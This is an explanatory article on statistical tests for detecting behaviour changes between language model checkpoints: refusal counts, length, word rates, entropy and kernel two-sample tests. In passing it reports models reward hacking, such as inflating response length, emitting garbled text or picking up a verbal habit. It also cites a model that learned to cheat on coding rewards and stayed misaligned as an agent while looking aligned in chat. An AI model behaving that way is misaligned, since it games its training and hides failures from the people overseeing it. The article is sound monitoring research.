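# Statistical comparison of model outputs between checkpoints to detect unannounced changes in behavior

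## What does it mean to compare two checkpoints of a language model?

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A checkpoint is a saved version of those weights, from one point in training or after one update. To compare two checkpoints, an engineer gives prompts to both, collects the responses, and tests whether the two sets of responses differ by more than chance would produce. Developers do this because a model's behavior can change unintentionally, for instance through a bug in the training code, and the graphs they watch during training do not always show the change.

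### Training stages and the checkpoints they leave

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At this point the model continues text and does not really answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later training stages, gave the name and the dates of the president's two terms, then stopped.

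Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but every example is now a question or instruction with a good answer. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the update makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. The reward may come from a reward model, which is a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, or from a program that checks something such as the answer to a math problem. Lambert warns that a reward model's score is only a proxy for what developers want, and that training can over-optimize it.

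*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a training pipeline in unusual detail. Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, and version 1.5 comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Both went through further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The smaller model also had a stage to align it with a published charter of principles. The team released checkpoints from successive stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also announces checkpoints from successive stages, for a model trained on AMD hardware.

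A single training stage has many more checkpoints. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses about forty checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3, whose first stage runs to step 1,413,814. It also uses checkpoints of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 taken every 60 steps. Nobody can read enough text from each checkpoint to notice gradual changes.

### Output distributions

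Put the same question to one checkpoint twice and the answers will usually differ. At each step the model supplies probabilities and the software draws one token at random according to them. An early draw that goes differently sends the rest of the response somewhere else. The probability of a whole response *y* of *L* tokens to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1}, x)

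A model's output distribution gives the probability of every possible response to each prompt in a set, under fixed sampling settings. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that if we compare a single answer from each model, any difference may be due only to the randomness of sampling. The complete distribution is too large to compute. Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10^1,277 possible responses of 250 tokens. Every practical method therefore works from samples.

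Comparing samples from two checkpoints requires choosing the prompts, the maximum response length, the decoding settings and the number of samples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, include these choices in their definition of the problem. In their main experiments they used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts, responses of up to 50 tokens, and an average of 10 samples per prompt. They left the temperature, which controls how random each draw is, at 1. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so a comparison checks only the top choice at each step and ignores the probabilities of the other tokens. The choice of prompts matters at least as much as the temperature. When Gao and colleagues audited companies that serve Llama models, coding and chat prompts exposed more deviations than the Wikipedia fragments did.

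Sampling settings can hide a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, increasing the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before each answer, its behavior was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters. Answers from the same weights with reasoning switched off shifted steadily as the share grew. A finding of "no change" therefore holds for the prompts and settings tested, but may not hold for others.

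### Where a change can come from

Most changes between checkpoints are intended. In the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, reinforcement learning cut the average response on three chat benchmarks from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then raised it to 495. Any monitor of response length would have correctly detected both changes, though neither involved a fault. Deliberate updates also have side effects. Xu and colleagues report that the preference and charter stages made their models refuse many more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

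Sometimes the weights are fine and the problem is in how the model is run. A company that serves a model may store the weights at lower precision to save money (quantization), add a statistical watermark to the text, or misconfigure decoding. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave responses from a different distribution than Meta's published weights. Similar problems can occur within a project. The script that converted Apertus checkpoints for evaluation silently dropped a setting for position embeddings, the part of the model that tracks word order. The converted copies therefore scored worse than the originals, and anyone comparing the scores could easily have blamed the training.

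Objective corruption is a bug or faulty reward signal that makes training push the model toward behavior its developers did not intend. In 2019 a flipped sign in OpenAI's code made training favor the text it should have discouraged, and in the more recent "goblin" case the reward encouraged an odd verbal habit.

Objective corruption is hard to detect because the usual metrics measure progress toward the objective. A loss curve records how well the model fits its training targets, whatever they are, and a reward curve records the number that the reward code computes. If a bug corrupts the target, the optimizer trains the model toward the corrupted target, and the curve still improves as expected.

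Xu and colleagues encountered several similar incidents, involving training data rather than rewards. Their launch scripts for the first 8-billion-weight run left out the English quality-web, mathematics and code portions of the corpus, which were scattered across personal directories. The loss on text eventually recovered, but the benchmark scores did not. The run's learning rate was also too high, so the missing data was not the only cause. During the first stage, the loss on text alone rose slowly, but the combined loss over text, images and audio stayed flat because averaging hid the increase.

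Aggregate checks did not detect another incident. Some image captions in an external dataset followed one repeated template and still contained parts of the instructions used to generate them. The pretrained model sometimes recited those instructions or applied the template to unrelated images. Reproducing these patterns fits the training data, so it would not be expected to raise the loss. The team found the problem by reading generated samples.

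Benchmarks cover only what somebody thought to measure, and people tend to average the scores, which can hide changes. In a preliminary run, Kaplan scored models on seven dimensions of alignment. The overall score did not change, even though two dimensions, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, shifted clearly. Kaplan also cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues that is a closer example of objective corruption. Their model learned to cheat on the rewards in its coding tasks and became misaligned well beyond those tasks. After further safety training on chat prompts, it looked aligned in chat evaluations but still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

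### The statistical vocabulary, with one example

Kaplan asks how to interpret a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Those would be the rates if two checkpoints each answered the same 1,000 prompts once, and a judge marked 4 answers from the older checkpoint and 9 from the newer one as misaligned.

The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same output distribution. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. One way to get it is a permutation test, which both Rauba and colleagues and Gao and colleagues describe. The test pools all 2,000 answers, shuffles them, deals them into two new piles of 1,000, and counts the bad answers in each. Under the null hypothesis, the labels "older" and "newer" are interchangeable, so the shuffled piles show how large a gap chance alone creates. Over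 many thousands of shuffles, a gap of five or more in either direction turns up about 27% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.27.

The tester picks a threshold in advance, very often 0.05, and raises an alarm only when the p-value falls below it, which does not happen in the example. The threshold sets the false positive rate, the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed. At 0.05, a team that compares forty pairs of identical models should expect about two alarms.

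A test that raises no alarm does not show that the checkpoints are the same. Power is the probability of an alarm when a change of a given size is present. If the true rates are 0.4% and 0.9%, a test with 1,000 answers on each side has a power of only about 20%. With ten times as many answers and the same rates, the counts become 40 and 90, the p-value falls to about one in 100,000, and the power rises to about 99%. The effect size, which is the difference between the two rates, is half a percentage point in both cases. A tiny p-value is evidence that a difference exists, but a large enough sample will produce one even when the difference is too small to matter.

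The arithmetic assumes that the answers are independent. Most questions in Kaplan's test appear in six paraphrases, and answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree. Counting those six answers separately would make the result look more certain than it is, so the statistics use the question as the unit of analysis.

A null test directly measures the noise in a particular check by comparing two independent samples from the same unchanged model as if they came from different models. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) ran one in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. They generated text from one model with different random seeds, and their test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of cases, as designed. Most published comparisons skip this step. Kaplan names a 2024 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou as the nearest precedent. That study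 measured how often one version gave a different answer when the same question was repeated, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

### Fixed prompts and live traffic

The discussion so far assumes that both checkpoints receive the same prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) explains that with shared prompts, a difference in the responses reflects the models and not the context. The same reasoning applies to monitoring over time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) monitors model services with the same prompt set for every service and keeps that set after each detected change.

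Comparing checkpoints on live traffic doesn't hold the prompts fixed. If π(x) is the share of prompt *x* among everything users send, and P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response *y* to it, then a log of conversations contains each pair with frequency π(x) × P(y | x). When an update replaces P with a new distribution Q and the prompts stay fixed, any systematic difference must come from the change to Q. In live logs, π can change too, because students return in September, a news story prompts new questions, a price cut attracts different users, or people write differently in response to changes in the model's answers. A change in π alone can make the average response longer, even if the weights stay the same.

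Fixed prompts make the comparison clearer but limit its coverage. They reveal only the behavior they happen to provoke, and a set written last year doesn't include what people have started asking for since. They may also look like a test. Kaplan found no sign that test-like questions distorted the results, but says that the possibility remains. Replaying a frozen sample of real prompts through both checkpoints avoids part of the problem, since the prompts are natural and π stays fixed. It does not capture how users would have reacted to the new answers.

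### Two checkpoints always differ

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sets of 1,000 examples with a very small learning rate, then tested whether its continuations of Wikipedia fragments had changed. After one pass through the data (42 update steps), their test detected the change more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code, which has little to do with Wikipedia. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of the same model, each on a different group of ordinary language tasks, and measured the toxicity of their text. On the strict settings, their test flagged all five versions every time.

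If two checkpoints have real training between them, the null hypothesis of no change is false before anyone collects a sample. Testing it shows little more than whether the sample was large enough to detect the difference. A developer wants to know whether the checkpoints differ in a way that matters, so the null hypothesis should allow small differences. Richter and colleagues replace "the two distributions are equal" with "the distance between them is at most ε", where the tolerance ε is the largest change the test should accept without raising an alarm.

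They tried tolerances from 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling parameters, up to 0.076, the distance to a version of the model trained to refuse less. Detection rates fell as the tolerance rose. To their surprise, the most toxic text came not from that version but from one fine-tuned on describing code, spotting stereotypes and altering sentences. A developer who only worried about suspicious-looking updates would have overlooked it.

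A tolerance shifts the question from whether a difference is statistically significant to whether it is important, which statistics cannot settle. The distance between outputs is a poor measure of harm. On coding problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relation between the distance separating two endpoints' outputs and the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.392, so distance accounted for about two fifths of the variation). A tolerance also doesn't help with a change so narrow that none of the test prompts elicit it. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to catch backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only in response to a rare trigger.

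The right threshold also depends on the quantity. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioral shift as a change larger than a threshold that people choose for each metric and application. Its worked example uses a drop in performance of more than 10 percentage points. That threshold may be sensible for benchmark accuracy, but for the rate of misaligned answers in Kaplan's question, it would not flag a rise from 0.4% to 10%.

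## What can length, refusal rate, vocabulary and entropy reveal?

The simplest way to compare two checkpoints is to reduce every response to one number or one yes-or-no label, then compare the results. Engineers commonly measure response length, refusal rate, the frequency of particular words, and how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. These measures take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint. When one triggers an alarm, a person can see at once which property changed, but each measure ignores nearly everything else in the text.

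### Response length

Length is a count of tokens or words. An average can hide a change, because if half the responses get shorter and the other half get longer, it may not move at all. The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test compares the whole distributions instead. For any length *x*, let F(x) be the share of responses that are no longer than *x*. The test finds the length at which the two checkpoints' shares differ most:

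D = max over x of | F_old(x) − F_new(x) |

If 60% of the older checkpoint's responses fit within 300 tokens and only 50% of the newer one's do, D is at least 0.10. With *n* responses from each checkpoint and a 5% false positive rate, the test flags a change when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.061 for 1,000 responses and 0.019 for 10,000. The test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, so it suits response lengths, which usually include a few very long outliers.

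The test is weak when a fault affects only those outliers. Suppose a bug makes one more response in a hundred run to the maximum length. D rises by at most 0.01, and a gap that small reaches the threshold only with about 37,000 responses per checkpoint. Counting the responses that hit the limit works much better. If their share rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, about 930 responses per checkpoint give an 80% chance of an alarm.

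Response length changes when a corrupted reward favors long answers or no longer requires a proper ending. It doesn't change when only the content does, as when a response gives the wrong dose instead of the right one.

### Refusal rate

For refusals the tester compares two proportions. If the checkpoints refuse p₁ and p₂ of the prompts, the two-proportion test divides the difference by its standard error:

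z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( p(1 − p) × 2/n )

where *p* is the rate in the pooled responses. At a 5% false positive rate, the test raises an alarm when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The number of responses that each checkpoint must supply for 80% power is approximately

n ≈ 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the false positive rate and 0.84 from the power.

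| Older checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | Responses needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% | 5% | 590 |
| 2% | 10% | 135 |
| 50% | 51% | 39,200 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample needed. A rise of one percentage point also takes about ten times as many answers to detect when the starting rate is 50% as when it is 2%. Detecting the rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% in the earlier example would take about 4,050 answers per checkpoint.

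These figures assume that the two sets of responses are unrelated. When both checkpoints answer the same prompts, McNemar's test can detect the same change with fewer prompts, because it uses only those on which the checkpoints disagree. In the most favorable case, the newer checkpoint refuses everything the older one refused, plus another 1% of the prompts. About 800 prompts would then be enough to detect the rise from 2% to 3%. Random sampling makes the responses less consistent than that, so more prompts are needed in practice.

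A faulty safety reward can raise or lower the refusal rate. But the subtly harmful medical advice in Kaplan's experiment would not change it as long as the model kept answering.

### Counting refusals

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three ways to identify refusals: searching for set phrases, running a classifier trained for the purpose, or asking a general-purpose language model to judge. Phrase matching requires the least computation. A typical list, in *Think Before Refusal* (2025), contains "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I'm unable", but also "I don't", which appears in many helpful answers, so human reviewers checked the matches.

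Phrase lists tend to miss refusals more often than they flag false ones. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The list was right in 93% of the cases it flagged, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because they were indirect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 160 responses, with 97.9% of the flags correct and 57.5% of the refusals found, but its reference labels came from an independent judge.

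If a refusal counter's error rate is constant, the main effect is that the tester needs more responses. For example, if the counter finds 57.5% of refusals and flags nothing else, a true rise from 2% to 3% appears as a rise from 1.15% to 1.73%, and the tester needs about 6,700 responses per checkpoint instead of 3,800. An error rate that changes between checkpoints is a more serious problem, because the test cannot distinguish it from a change in the model's behavior.

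In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a detector that matches the opening words of a response missed 225 of 1,107 refusals from one model and 28 of 1,110 from another. If two checkpoints both refused 10% of prompts but phrased their refusals as differently as those two models, the measured refusal rates would be 8.0% and 9.7%. With 4,000 responses per checkpoint, the two-proportion test would then raise a false alarm about 80% of the time. Two checkpoints of one model will usually resemble each other more than two separate models do, but updates often change a model's tone.

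Punctuation can also change the refusal count. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found that treating curly and straight apostrophes alike raised the number of flagged responses only from 67 to 68, but a checkpoint that switched entirely from one apostrophe to the other could seem to stop saying "I can't". The same audit found that 63 of the 67 flags were correct. The other four were triggered by phrases in the middle of substantive answers. They included the only flag for Gemma 3 and the only one for Mistral, so the whole count may consist of errors for models that almost never refuse.

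A third problem is that damaged output could make a broken checkpoint look unusually compliant. *Look Before You Steer* pushes a model's internal activations in a chosen direction with increasing force, until the text collapses into repetition. The repeated text contains no refusal phrases, so the counter scores it as compliance. The counter's agreement with the judge fell to 60% and then 50% at the two strongest settings.

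A good classifier removes much of this error. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* finds that a model fine-tuned to recognize refusals agreed with human labels about as well as two human annotators agreed with each other (0.80 against 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). A judging model still needs written rules. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge a third label, "ambiguous", for cases such as a response asking for text that the user forgot to paste. *Think Before Refusal* warns that a judging model may also refuse to assess a prompt that looks harmful. A team should hand-label a sample from both checkpoints however it counts refusals, since accuracy measured on the older checkpoint may not hold for the newer one.

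### Word rates

To compare how often two checkpoints use a word, the tester divides its occurrences *k* by the total number of words *N* in each sample and takes the ratio:

rate ratio = (k_new / N_new) / (k_old / N_old)

A word's frequency ratio is its rate in the newer checkpoint's output divided by its rate in the older one's. A 95% confidence interval runs from this ratio divided by exp(1.96 × √(1/k_old + 1/k_new)) to the ratio multiplied by the same factor, where k_old and k_new are the word's counts in the two outputs. If a word appears 20 times in a million words from the older checkpoint and 44 times in a million from the newer one, the ratio is 2.2 and the interval goes from about 1.3 to 3.7. Since the interval excludes 1, the test flags a change in the word's frequency.

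The statistical power to detect a change in a word's frequency depends on how many times the word occurs, so rare words need a lot of text. Detecting a doubling in frequency with 80% power takes about 25 occurrences in the older checkpoint's sample. For a word that appears once in 100,000 words, that is about 2.5 million words per checkpoint, or 10,000 responses of 250 words each.

The interval also assumes that occurrences of a word are independent, but they cluster within responses. One story about a dragon may contain "dragon" thirty times. The tester can avoid this problem by counting the responses that contain the word at least once and using the two-proportion test again.

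Word rates are well suited to detecting a verbal habit encouraged by a reward. They would also have revealed the Apertus captions that contained the instructions for writing them, if anybody had searched for those phrases. They are poor at detecting a reversed judgment, because "the treatment is safe" and "the treatment is not safe" differ by one very common word.

Some vocabulary measures don't need a word list. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on a small reasoning model from Zyphra, describes two used throughout reinforcement learning. The first is the share of tokens whose ID numbers fall in the top tenth of the tokenizer's range, a rough stand-in for rare tokens. A rise in this share often came before other signs of trouble. The second measures how well a file-compression algorithm shrinks each chunk of a response, given the text just before it. A chunk that shrinks to less than 5%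 of its original size is almost certainly repetition, and the training code then gives the response no reward, even if the final answer is correct. Both measures target gibberish and loops, so they could miss a change in what the model says if the text stays fluent.

### Token entropy

Entropy describes the probabilities behind the text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual formula for the entropy at position *t*, where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary:

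H_t = − Σ p(v) log p(v)

If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give 0.69 and ten give 2.30. Calculating entropy requires the full set of next-token probabilities, which a developer has for their own checkpoints but an outside customer generally does not.

Neighboring tokens are not independent, and neither are the answers to paraphrased questions in Kaplan's test. The tester therefore averages the entropy within each response, then within each prompt, and takes the difference between the checkpoints for each prompt. The permutation test randomly flips the signs of these differences instead of reshuffling the responses.

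Entropy falls when training keeps rewarding the same kind of response, and the size of the measured drop depends on the prompts. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that training on mathematics lowered entropy more on mathematical prompts than on others. A monitor that uses only general chat prompts would therefore underestimate the change.

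Entropy also doesn't show which tokens are likely. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1 has the same entropy, 0.33 nats, as one with the probabilities reversed. Training on an objective with its sign flipped could in principle reverse a model's preferences without changing its entropy.

### An experiment with features of generated text

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, tested whether such simple measures can detect that a company has replaced the model behind a service. They collected 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from each of five OpenAI completion models and ran K-S tests on 12 features of the individual texts. The features included word count, the share of long words, sentiment, readability, two measures of vocabulary diversity, several scores from a psychological dictionary program, and perplexity, which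 measures how poorly another language model (here GPT-2) predicts the text.

As a null test, the team split each model's texts in half and compared the perplexities. None of the five comparisons gave an alarm (p-values from 0.23 to 0.90). This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a test with a 5% false positive rate would pass all five checks 77% of the time. Comparisons between successive models all showed overwhelming differences in perplexity.

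The harder experiment mixed outputs from text-davinci-003 and its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Each comparison was between two collections whose shares of the successor's text differed by a fixed amount, from 1% to 10%. This resembles a fault that completely changes a few percent of responses and leaves the rest unchanged. Word count was the most sensitive feature. With 11,000 texts in each collection, it detected 97% of the 3% differences and none of the 2% differences. With 22,000, it detected 84% of the 2% differences and none of the 1% differences.

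The test failed at 1% because no feature could have reliably passed the alarm threshold. When two mixtures differ by a fraction δ, the largest gap between their distributions, D, is δ times the gap between the two pure models, which cannot exceed 1. A 1% difference therefore produces a D of at most 0.01, apart from sampling noise, while the threshold for 22,000 texts is about 0.013.

The jump from 0% to 97% was sudden because the collections overlapped, which removed most of the chance variation between them. In the perplexity tests, the two comparisons at 1% gave p-values of 1.000 and 0.995, much closer to 1 than independent samples usually produce. With fresh samples each time, detection would probably improve gradually as the difference grew, so a developer should not treat 3% as a sharp limit.

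Word count also benefited from the large difference in length between this pair's texts. Based on the token totals, the successor's texts averaged about 284 tokens and the older model's about 107. The same test would be much less sensitive with two checkpoints that write at similar length. The share of long words, which Dima and colleagues found reliable for telling whole models apart, detected none of the mixtures, even at 10%, so the best feature for one change can be useless for another. Combining all the features, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests, detected every 4% difference with 11,000 texts and every 3% difference with 22,000.

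In a final experiment, the team changed the system prompt of Meta's Llama 3 70B instead of its weights, and collected 3,000 book reviews under each of three prompts. One prompt was plain, and the other two added an instruction to ignore the sentence that followed, which called the model the saddest or the happiest ever. A reader would likely have missed the effect because the individual reviews looked normal, but the K-S test on sentiment separated all three sets. The average score, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 with the plain prompt to 0.42 with the sad sentence and 0.48 with the happy one. Since even the happy sentence lowered the score, the direction of the shift would have misled anyone trying to guess the cause.

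All five completion models are old, and OpenAI retired four of them in January 2024. The comparisons were also between different models, whose outputs probably differ more than those of neighboring checkpoints.

### Length and entropy as warnings during reinforcement learning

Length inflation, in which responses grow steadily longer without a matching gain in quality, is a frequent symptom of a faulty reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, identifies writing style, particularly length, as the feature that training most often exploits. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training against a reward model lengthened Qwen3-8B's average response on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified reward raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average length of 1,178 tokens, so the model did not need the extra tokens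 to improve.

Two development teams found faults in their rewards because response length grew and reward did not. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning, compares two rules for response format on a model with 104 billion weights. Under the looser rule, length climbed rapidly while the reward stayed flat. The team read the raw text and found that the model was adding endless garbled characters after its answer. A stricter rule, which gave credit only to responses that ended properly, stopped the growth. The two runs differed only in the rule, so this is good evidence that the looser rule caused the growth.

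The ZAYA1 team saw the same pattern in early stress tests and attributed it to a penalty meant to keep the model close to the earlier copy that had generated the text. The code summed the penalty over all the tokens in a response. For tokens from an outdated copy, the sum tended to be negative, so subtracting it increased the reward. A longer response could therefore receive a larger bonus regardless of quality. The team removed the penalty, but calls this account a "working explanation" and did not test it in a controlled experiment.

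As with the Apertus updates, a large change in length can be harmless. *JustRL* (2025) reports a healthy run in which the average response shrank from about 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 while the reward rose. Runs with identical rewards can also differ in length. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), three runs trained a model to write records for checking radiograph reports. In two runs, the records grew to averages of 498 and 597 tokens. In the third, they shrank to 167 tokens at step 33, then returned to 414 by step 40, about where the other two runs had started. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints could have missed this drop and recovery.

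Growth in response length is less ambiguous on questions that the model already answers correctly, because it is harder to attribute to more careful reasoning on difficult problems. *Ring-Zero* reports that responses to such questions kept getting longer during standard training, although accuracy on them could not improve.

Entropy collapse is a steep fall in entropy to a very low level, after which the model produces nearly the same response every time. In the *Ring-Zero* experiments, small numerical differences between the software that generated text and the software that computed updates grew until entropy dropped to zero and the reward crashed, within about 800 steps. A corrected calculation kept the run stable. The published curves connect the collapse to the failure, but they do not show how much warning an engineer would have had.

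A moderate fall in entropy is less informative. *UloRL* (2025) shows entropy declining gradually in ordinary training runs of all three models it examines. Jin and colleagues trained only one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics and found that the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, and between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematical benchmarks. The model still improved when they held entropy near its starting level, and its accuracy on a competition benchmark ended higher than in the run whose entropy collapsed. Collapse also made the model overconfident, with a smaller gap between the probabilities it gave to correct and incorrect responses.

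Entropy can also rise when a run breaks. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, lists an entropy collapse followed by an explosion among the standard symptoms of a broken run and recommends checking entropy, the spread of rewards and length together. The advice comes from one practitioner's runs on one or a few GPUs. Most of the other evidence comes from developers describing their own training. The evidence shows that length and entropy often change when something breaks, but nobody can calculate a false positive rate from it without a count of healthy runs in which they changed just as much.

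### The words that somebody thought to count

*R²PO* (2026) describes a training reward that checked whether a response contained the markers for reasoning and for the answer, but not how many times they appeared. Late in training, the model began to produce redundant reasoning blocks. The reward did not penalize them, but the evaluation script allowed only one block and rejected these responses. A table of error rates by training step shows the behavior emerging. Counting the markers would have been easy, but the researchers had to diagnose the fault before they knew what to count.

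The same limit applies to any list of words. A count of "goblin" would reveal the verbal habit of OpenAI's models only if "goblin" was already on the list. Counting every word in the vocabulary removes the need to choose words in advance, but it requires thousands of simultaneous tests and still misses habits that don't show up in any single word, such as flattery or a new willingness to guess. Lists also go out of date. *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training a search agent, calls it impractical to write fixed rules for every way of gaming a reward, because the model's behavior keeps changing during training.

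## How does a two-sample test on text or embeddings work?

A two-sample test on text compares whole responses, so the tester doesn't have to choose a word or feature to count in advance but does have to define what makes two responses similar. That definition determines which changes the test can detect. The best-known version is the kernel test, which *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) credits to a 2007 paper by Arthur Gretton and colleagues. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are.

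### The kernel test, step by step

If two checkpoints have the same output distribution, a response from the older one should resemble a response from the newer one as much as it resembles another response from the older one. If the distribution has changed, responses from the same checkpoint will on average resemble each other more than responses from different checkpoints. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures this difference in similarity.

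The tester first sends the same prompts to both checkpoints and collects the responses, then chooses a similarity function *k* and calculates

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)]

Here X and X′ are two independent responses from the older checkpoint, Y and Y′ are two from the newer one, and E stands for the average. With real samples, the tester averages over all available pairs, usually leaving out the comparison of each response with itself because it would inflate the similarity within each set. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives a version for samples of different sizes. Gao and colleagues also set the similarity of responses to different prompts to zero, so their test only compares responses to the same prompt.

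The last step is to find out how large MMD² would be if nothing had changed. This depends on both the outputs and the similarity function, so no standard table gives it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, recommend the same permutation procedure as in the earlier example of misaligned answers. The tester recalculates MMD² after each shuffle, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. If each prompt has equal numbers of responses from the two checkpoints, the tester should shuffle within each prompt to preserve that balance.

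A developer who can sample the older checkpoint freely can instead draw many pairs of fresh samples from it and calculate MMD² for each pair, which estimates the distribution of MMD² under the null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times for their main results, and shuffling gave similar power.

### A calculation by hand

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and the similarity function is 1 for two identical outputs and 0 for two different ones. The older checkpoint refuses 10% of the time and the newer one 20%.

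- Two responses from the older checkpoint match with probability 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82.
- Two responses from the newer checkpoint match with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68.
- One response from each matches with probability 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74.

MMD² = 0.82 + 0.68 − 2(0.74) = 0.02

For any two refusal rates p₁ and p₂, the formula reduces to 2(p₁ − p₂)². It is zero only when the rates are equal, and halving their difference divides MMD² by four.

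The value of 0.02 assumes that the tester knows the true rates. If 100 responses from each checkpoint contain 10 and 20 refusals, the estimate is 0.015. Shuffling produces a value at least that large about 7% of the time, so a test with a threshold of 0.05 does not detect a difference. With 200 responses from each and the same rates, the p-value falls below 0.01. Very small samples can give a negative estimate. With 10 responses from each checkpoint and one and two refusals, the estimate is −0.036 because, by chance, responses matched slightly less often within the sets than across them.

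In this example the kernel test gives the same p-value as a permutation test on the refusal rates, so it adds nothing. It becomes useful when responses are long and can differ in thousands of ways.

### How the similarity function limits the test

One of the crudest similarity functions for long text depends only on whether each response passes an automatic check, such as the unit tests for a coding problem. The kernel test then detects changes in accuracy and nothing else. Two checkpoints that fail equally often, one with plausible code and the other with gibberish, would have an MMD of zero.

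Exact match, used in the calculation above, is at the other extreme. With enough samples, it can detect any difference between two output distributions. But two long responses are almost never identical, so a realistic sample may contain no matches, which makes all three terms of the formula zero.

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token, so responses that match only partly still contribute information. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital was Paris" agree at three of four positions if each word is one token. Gao and colleagues prove that the MMD with this kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it misses changes in how tokens combine. Suppose a prompt asks for a household substance and whether a small amount is safe to swallow. The older checkpoint answers "aspirin safe" half the time and "bleach dangerous" the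 other half, while the newer one answers "aspirin dangerous" and "bleach safe" equally often. Each word is as common at its position as before, so the Hamming MMD is zero, even though every answer is now wrong. The exact-match kernel would give an MMD² of 1, the largest value possible when each checkpoint splits its answers evenly between two responses.

The Hamming kernel can also exaggerate small changes. If a checkpoint starts adding "Sure," to the beginning of its responses, every later token shifts and no longer lines up with its counterpart. Edit distance (Levenshtein distance) avoids this by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Gao and colleagues converted an edit distance *d* into a similarity of exp(−d), which gives two responses ten edits apart a similarity of only 0.00005. Their edit-distance kernel therefore behaves almost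 like exact match on long text, which probably explains why it performed poorly.

An all-substrings kernel counts every run of tokens that two responses share, wherever it appears. Like exact match, it can in theory detect any difference, and it would catch the swapped pairs in the aspirin example. It was so slow to compute that Gao and colleagues estimated its power from 20 simulations instead of 100.

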